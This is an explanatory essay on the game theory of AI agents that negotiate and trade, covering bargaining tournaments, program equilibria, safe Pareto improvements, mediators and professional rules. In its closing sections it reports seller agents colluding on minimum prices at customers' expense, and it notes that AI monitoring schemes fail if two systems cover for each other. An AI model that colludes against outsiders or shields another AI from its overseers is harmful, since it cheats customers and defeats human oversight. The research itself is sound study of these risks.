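Sellers did better partly because they named the first price. The most accommodating buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, conceded fastest and got the smallest share, but it also closed the fewest deals, at 86.4%. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions. It closed more deals than any other model in both roles. A model could therefore open with a tough price without being so rigid afterward that talks deadlocked.

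The figures also imply that o3, as a buyer, closed at least 90% of possible deals with a copy of itself. It closed 98.0% on average against five opponents, including o3, so even if it closed every deal with the other four, its rate against itself was at least 5 × 98 − 400 = 90%. The buyer got 32.3% of the surplus in the deals that two copies of o3 completed, or at least 29% on average across all their possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 11.6% from o3 even in the deals it completed.

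A principal buying from o3 would therefore gain by sending o3 instead of Flash, and the stronger buyer would cause few failed talks. This looks like a contest over shares rather than the prisoner's dilemma above, where two tough agents waste 30% of the surplus. But the tournament didn't penalize delay, so its results couldn't show that kind of loss.

In the 200 listings where no price suited both sides, every deal was a mistake for at least one side. GPT-4.1 sellers accepted such a deal in 11.5% of cases when facing an o3 buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers did so in 9.5%. When both sides were o3, the seller never accepted one. The sellers who accepted sold at a loss and would have done better to walk away, however tough the buyer was.

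### Habits that look like equilibria

Researchers sometimes use the word "equilibrium" loosely. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found that models settled into distinct styles, and called these styles "model-specific strategic equilibria". In one test, six models traded an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, and each model played 120 games in each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but poorly as a buyer, GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in either role.

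A stable bargaining style isn't part of a Nash equilibrium if a different style would earn more. Choosing GPT-4.1 mini therefore wasn't an equilibrium choice, because all six models faced the same opponents and a principal using it would have gained by switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models' opening prices also suggest habit. Ríos and colleagues drew sellers' costs from 20 to 40 and buyers' values from 60 to 80, but many sellers opened at 50 whatever their cost. Every buyer would have gained at least 10 at that price. A seller with a cost of 30 who opened at 50 to a buyer with a value of 70 could get at most half the surplus. Opening prices also correlated strongly with final prices, at about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that sellers would have gained by asking for more, but only a test with higher openings against the same buyers could confirm it.

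### When both sides send the same model

In the random equilibria described so far, the two sides choose independently, but copies of one model often don't. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance" because they tend to act alike in situations where people would act differently. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name.

In the demand game where each party can ask for 40 or 60, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random, asking for 60 with probability 1/3. If two copies of an agent played this way but always made the same choice, they would both ask for 60 one time in three.

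| | Parties choose independently | Copies always choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Both ask for 60 and get nothing | 11% | 33% |
| One asks for 60, the other for 40 | 44% | 0% |
| Both ask for 40 | 44% | 67% |
| Average payoff for each | 40 | 26.7 |

Each copy is as greedy as before, but the pair earns a third less. Their behaviour is also no longer an equilibrium, because a copy about to ask for 60 would gain by asking for 40 instead if it knew the other would also ask for 60.

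Larger groups face more risk of sudden collapse. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of defecting in each round. If they choose independently, an average of one agent defects per round, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they are copies that always choose alike, all ten defect in one round out of ten, on average.

Anthropic reports this kind of collapse in its repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no payoffs or figures, so it is hard to tell whether any agent would have gained by continuing to cooperate. Once all the others were defecting, an agent that cooperated alone would probably have lost even more. The group may have collapsed all at once because the agents were similar, and failed to recover because each acted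 in its own interest.

Acting alike doesn't always harm the agents. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, they began colluding almost immediately if they could talk privately, and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. In both cases, the coordination would have cost their customers money.

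Copies in different roles can also act differently. In the Yale tournament, o3 conceded more than any other model as a seller and less than any other as a buyer, which may have helped its copies agree with each other. The risk is greatest when copies face the same situation with the same information, as in the demand game.

### Which failures better play would remove

The contracts that left out an option both sides wanted fail the test most clearly, because either agent could have proposed it and the other would have had no reason to object. Deals that break a principal's limit also fail, because the agent could have refused them. So do collapsed auctions in which a seller asked less than the item was worth to a buyer, since that buyer would have gained by bidding more.

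Greedy play in social dilemmas, by contrast, can be an equilibrium. In the coin-dividing game Trust-and-Split, an agent that gave way while the other demanded every coin would have ended the round with nothing. Neither agent could gain within a round by changing its play alone, so the outcome is an equilibrium of that round. For the same reason, mutual defection is an equilibrium in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and it can also be one in a repeated game.

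Agents with incompatible standards of fairness are playing something like the game of chicken. If both refuse to adapt and get nothing, either would have gained by accepting the other's standard. But a principal who expects the other side to give way has a reason to send an agent that won't adapt. A particular clash can therefore be a mistake and still result from an equilibrium in which principals sometimes risk sending such agents.

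The outcomes of the nuclear crisis games are hard to classify as equilibria or mistakes. GPT-5.2 did much better in the games with deadlines, where it escalated, which suggests that restraint didn't help it under those rules. But those games also had different stories from the games without deadlines. A proper test would replay the same crisis against the same opponent and change only GPT-5.2's moves.

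More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at taking advantage of weaker ones. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models in over 5,000 games where agents divided items, negotiated treaties or set shared budgets. Greater capability raised both the agents' joint efficiency and the amount stronger agents extracted from weaker ones. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably improve their results.

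Suppose two weak agents waste 20 of a surplus of 100 and earn 40 each. If one principal upgrades, the strong agent earns 60 and the weak one 30. If both upgrade, each earns 47. Upgrading is better whatever the other principal does, like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both principals end up better off than if neither had upgraded. A principal who can't afford the better model drops from 40 to 30 when the other upgrades.

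## What would lead AI agents to better outcomes?

Better models can remove mistakes but not a bad outcome that is already an equilibrium. Avoiding such an outcome requires changing something about the game, such as what the agents know about each other, what they lose if a negotiation fails, or who enforces promises.

### Agents that can read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a buyer and a supplier each gain 3 if both keep their word and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheater gains 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose the buyer and the supplier each submit a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed for this case in 2004. The program keeps its word if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise.

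If both principals submit this program, each gains 3. A principal who submits anything else can gain at most 1, because the other's program then cheats. Neither can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, called a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to a 1984 paper, which predates the term.

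Cooperation that requires an exact copy is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a trivial difference between the two programs, such as an added comment, makes them defect. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would both end up with 1, even if both had meant to cooperate.

Later designs depend on what the other program does instead of how its code is written. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) use mathematical proofs. A simple program of this type cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise, so a defector can never exploit it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs can each prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

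1. If there is a proof of X, each program will find it and cooperate, so X will be true.
2. The programs' own proof system can establish step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X.
4. So there is a proof of X. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs have to stop searching at some point, and the 2016 paper extends the argument to programs that do.

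A program can also simulate its counterpart. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program cooperates outright and the others copy it. If the probability is 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. With three players, however, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations can multiply without end.

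These results are mathematical, and language models are much harder to analyse than programs a few lines long, which can themselves be difficult. For example, earlier work had left open what happens when two particular proof-based programs meet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled that question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

Agents may not need complete knowledge of each other, though. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponent, such as when an agent can question another model but can't see inside it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs spread. Other researchers have studied agents that see only a single number measuring how similar they are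 to each other.

A more serious problem is that readable code makes greedy commitments believable too. A program that always asks for 90 out of 100 leaves any program that reads it with a choice between 10 and nothing. Reading code can replace trust, but the parties still need a shared idea of the right split, because program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could guarantee itself. Reading code could also reveal a principal's reservation value, the worst deal the principal would accept.

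### Making a failed negotiation less costly

Principals who can't agree on who should get the larger share may still be able to agree on a way to lose less when talks fail. In the demand game where each agent asks for 40 or 60, both get nothing if both ask for 60. The principals could instead arrange for those demands to lead to a standard contract worth 20 to each.

Agents that know about the contract will take more risks. With the contract, asking for 60 brings 60(1 − q) + 20q on average, where q is the probability that the other agent also asks for 60. This equals the safe 40 when q = 1/2, compared with q = 1/3 without the contract. Clashes therefore become more than twice as common, and each principal still averages 40.

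In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way around this. In the example, the principals would tell their agents to choose demands as if a clash still left both with nothing, even though the contract would apply.

| Arrangement | Chance of a clash | Each principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A clash leaves both with nothing | 11% | 40 |
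| Standard contract, and agents take it into account | 25% | 40 |
| Standard contract, and agents choose as if it didn't exist | 11% | 42.2 |

The improvement is small, but the principals don't have to predict what their agents will do. The agents still make the same demands they would have made before. The arrangement is "safe" because each principal gets the same as before if those demands don't clash, and 20 more if they do. The principals also don't have to decide who deserves the 60.

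The arrangement requires the principals to trust each other's instructions to their agents. If one agent follows it and asks for 60 a third of the time, the other could always ask for 60 and earn 60 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3, or about 46.7. Each principal therefore has a reason to cheat unless the other can check its agent's instructions, perhaps by reading the agent's code. The principals might also disagree about the terms of the standard contract, since even one worth 30 to one party and 10 to the other would be better for both than nothing.

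The method also assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Language models usually do, but in Bin Tareaf's tests, changing how a game was presented sometimes changed their choices.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

If somebody can enforce a contract, the buyer and supplier no longer have a reason to cheat. A fine of more than 2 is enough, because a lone cheater would then earn less than 3 and a cheater facing another cheater would lose money. If only a quarter of cheating were detected, the fine would have to be more than 8.

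Enforcement matters because instructions alone often fail. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of language-model agents in 15 scenarios. Telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough when breaking the rule was profitable and nothing in the environment enforced it. Agents with different constraints could also stay deadlocked when a moderator only summarised the discussion and nobody had the power to arbitrate.

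Anthropic saw a similar need for rules when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted only 117. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on best practices, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to collaborate. A limit on requests built into the system would depend less on that willingness.

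Mediators can help agents find a deal as well as keep one. In the trading experiment described earlier, a mediator with access to both sides' exact values proposed swaps that achieved almost all the possible gains. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, tried to build a standard of fairness into a system that proposes how to divide the gains. They argue that systems trained on human negotiations learn to copy people's inefficient deals. Their system instead adjusts each proposal towards the Nash bargaining solution, and away from any division that would leave a party worse off than no deal.

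All the adjusted system's proposals left both parties at least as well off as no deal. On a measure of closeness to the Nash solution, it scored 99% on artificial problems, 89% on the conversations about books, hats and balls that Lewis and colleagues collected, and 54% on another set of human negotiations. These scores were 20 to 60 percentage points higher than those of similar systems without the adjustment.

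However, the system relies on each party to report its fallback, and parties may lie. Suppose a good costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the buyer falsely claimed that another shop sells it for 80, the price under the Nash solution would fall from 70 to 60, and the buyer would gain 10. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which also covers mediators, limits how far better rules could solve this problem.

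Agents may also behave better when they have a reputation to protect. In Perrault and Wilder's simulation, two of the three models were more generous when future partners would see their choices. But reputation works only if other agents can punish cheaters, which they can't do if a cheater returns under a new name. Anthropic notes that agents now enter markets with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, and that people can copy or repurpose them at will. Reputations may therefore have to belong to the agents' principals or developers.

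Agents can also sanction each other, but they lose a lot if they do it badly, as the high-effort o3-mini agents did in the public-goods experiment.

### Training agents to cooperate

Developers can also try to train agents to aim for good outcomes for both sides. But such agents need a way to make exploiting them unprofitable, which Cao and colleagues' prosocial agents lacked.

Suppose the buyer and supplier trade repeatedly and give each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The table shows a partner's total earnings from trading with each of two kinds of cooperative agent.

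| Agent's rule | Partner always keeps its word | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep its word | 30 | 50 |
| Keep its word at first, then copy the partner's last move | 30 | 14 |

A selfish partner would cheat the first agent in every round, but would do better by cooperating with the second.

Retaliation can also start a feud. If two agents copy each other's last move and one cheats by mistake, they take turns cheating each other and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Occasional forgiveness would end the feud, but if an agent forgives too often, its partner can profit by cheating once and then cooperating again. Cheating once gains the partner 2 immediately. If the agent forgives with probability g, the partner's expected loss in the next round is 0.9 × 3 × (1 − g). This loss exceeds the gain if g is below about 0.26, so the agent can safely forgive about a quarter of betrayals.

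In a one-off negotiation, a known habit of refusing unfair offers can serve the same purpose.

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train language models to behave this way, though not every training run succeeded. Agents that retaliate also have to recognise what counts as cheating. Stastny and colleagues built agents that sometimes punished partners that were being fair by a different standard.

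Even if training succeeds, a short instruction to maximise the model's own payoff may override that training once the model is deployed. Principals who expect to gain from a selfish agent may give it that instruction.

### Rules for agents that represent people

Developers could limit what principals can ask of their agents, much as professional rules limit what clients can ask of their lawyers. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article about the Financial Times report, says Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable.

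One idea was to have users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese article about the same report, adds that the company was studying norms for negotiations between models. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

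*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It also lets Claude treat another agent with suspicion if that agent is clearly acting in bad faith. The honesty requirement seems to rule out inventing a rival offer, but it is less clear what "considerate" requires. For example, if a buyer would pay up to 100 for a good that costs the seller 40, the rule doesn't specify whether the seller's agent may hold out for 95.

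Agents lost very little by considering the other side in Project Swap, the book-trading experiment. Colliander reports that 201 employees took part, and that half the agents were told to be ruthless while the others were told to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference. Some of the cooperative agents accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. But this is a small sacrifice with second-hand books, and a principal selling a house might be less willing to make it.

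Honesty can cost an agent much more if the other side isn't honest. In the sealed-bid trade described earlier, an honest seller who faces a strategic buyer gets about half as much as when both shade their prices. A strict rule of honesty that applied to only one company's agents could therefore hurt that company's customers, while the same rule for everyone's agents would benefit both sides on average. A rule against lying is less demanding than honesty in this example, because it lets an agent keep its reservation value private.

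Honesty also doesn't guarantee a good deal. The honest agents that Li and colleagues tested lost almost as much joint value as those that were allowed to mislead.

Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human professionals. An American stockbroker must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients, which would address the main problem in Project Swap. If certification were reliable, agents could also use it to learn which rules their counterparts follow, without reading each other's code.

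### When cooperation harms outsiders

So far, better cooperation has meant a better outcome for everyone in the deal, but agents can also cooperate at somebody else's expense. In one pricing game, for example, Anthropic's seller agents agreed on minimum prices through a private channel. The sellers all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to their cost. But in the first round, one of Anthropic's agents wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

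To see who loses from such an agreement, suppose four sellers each pay 10 for an item. Eighty customers would pay up to 20, and another twenty up to 13. At a competitive price of 10, everyone buys. If the sellers agree on a minimum price of 15, the second group stops buying.

| Price | Sellers' total gain | Customers' total gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 860 | 860 |
| 15 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

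The sellers have escaped their own social dilemma, but the customers lose more than the sellers gain.

No court would enforce this agreement, but the sellers may keep it anyway. Each of the four sellers earns 100 a round at a price of 15. A seller that charged slightly less could take almost the whole 400 for one round, but the others might then cut their prices to 10 permanently. If each round has δ times the weight of the one before, keeping the agreement is worth 100/(1 − δ), which is at least 400 when δ ≥ 3/4. With eight sellers, each would earn only 50 a round, and δ would have to be at least 7/8.

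Anthropic also calls it collusion when agents that could see only public listings matched each other's prices. But matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers competing hard on identical goods may also end up charging the same price. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Other experiments make collusion a plausible explanation. Huang and colleagues found that seller agents without a communication channel could gradually come to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues had shown in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that much simpler pricing algorithms can learn to do this without communicating.

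Cooperation between AI agents could also harm outsiders other than customers. In some proposed safety methods, one AI system checks another's work or argues against it, and these methods fail if the two systems cover for each other. Because of this risk, Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma as something to prevent. On that view, their finding that transparency increases cooperation is a reason to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

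Whether agents should be able to read each other's code or talk privately therefore depends on whom their agreement would harm. A private conversation between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may help them find a deal that benefits both principals, but one between two sellers may help them overcharge everyone else. Banning private channels between sellers would make explicit price agreements harder, but it wouldn't stop the price matching in Anthropic's game. The agents there needed only a public list of prices, which customers also use to find the cheapest seller.
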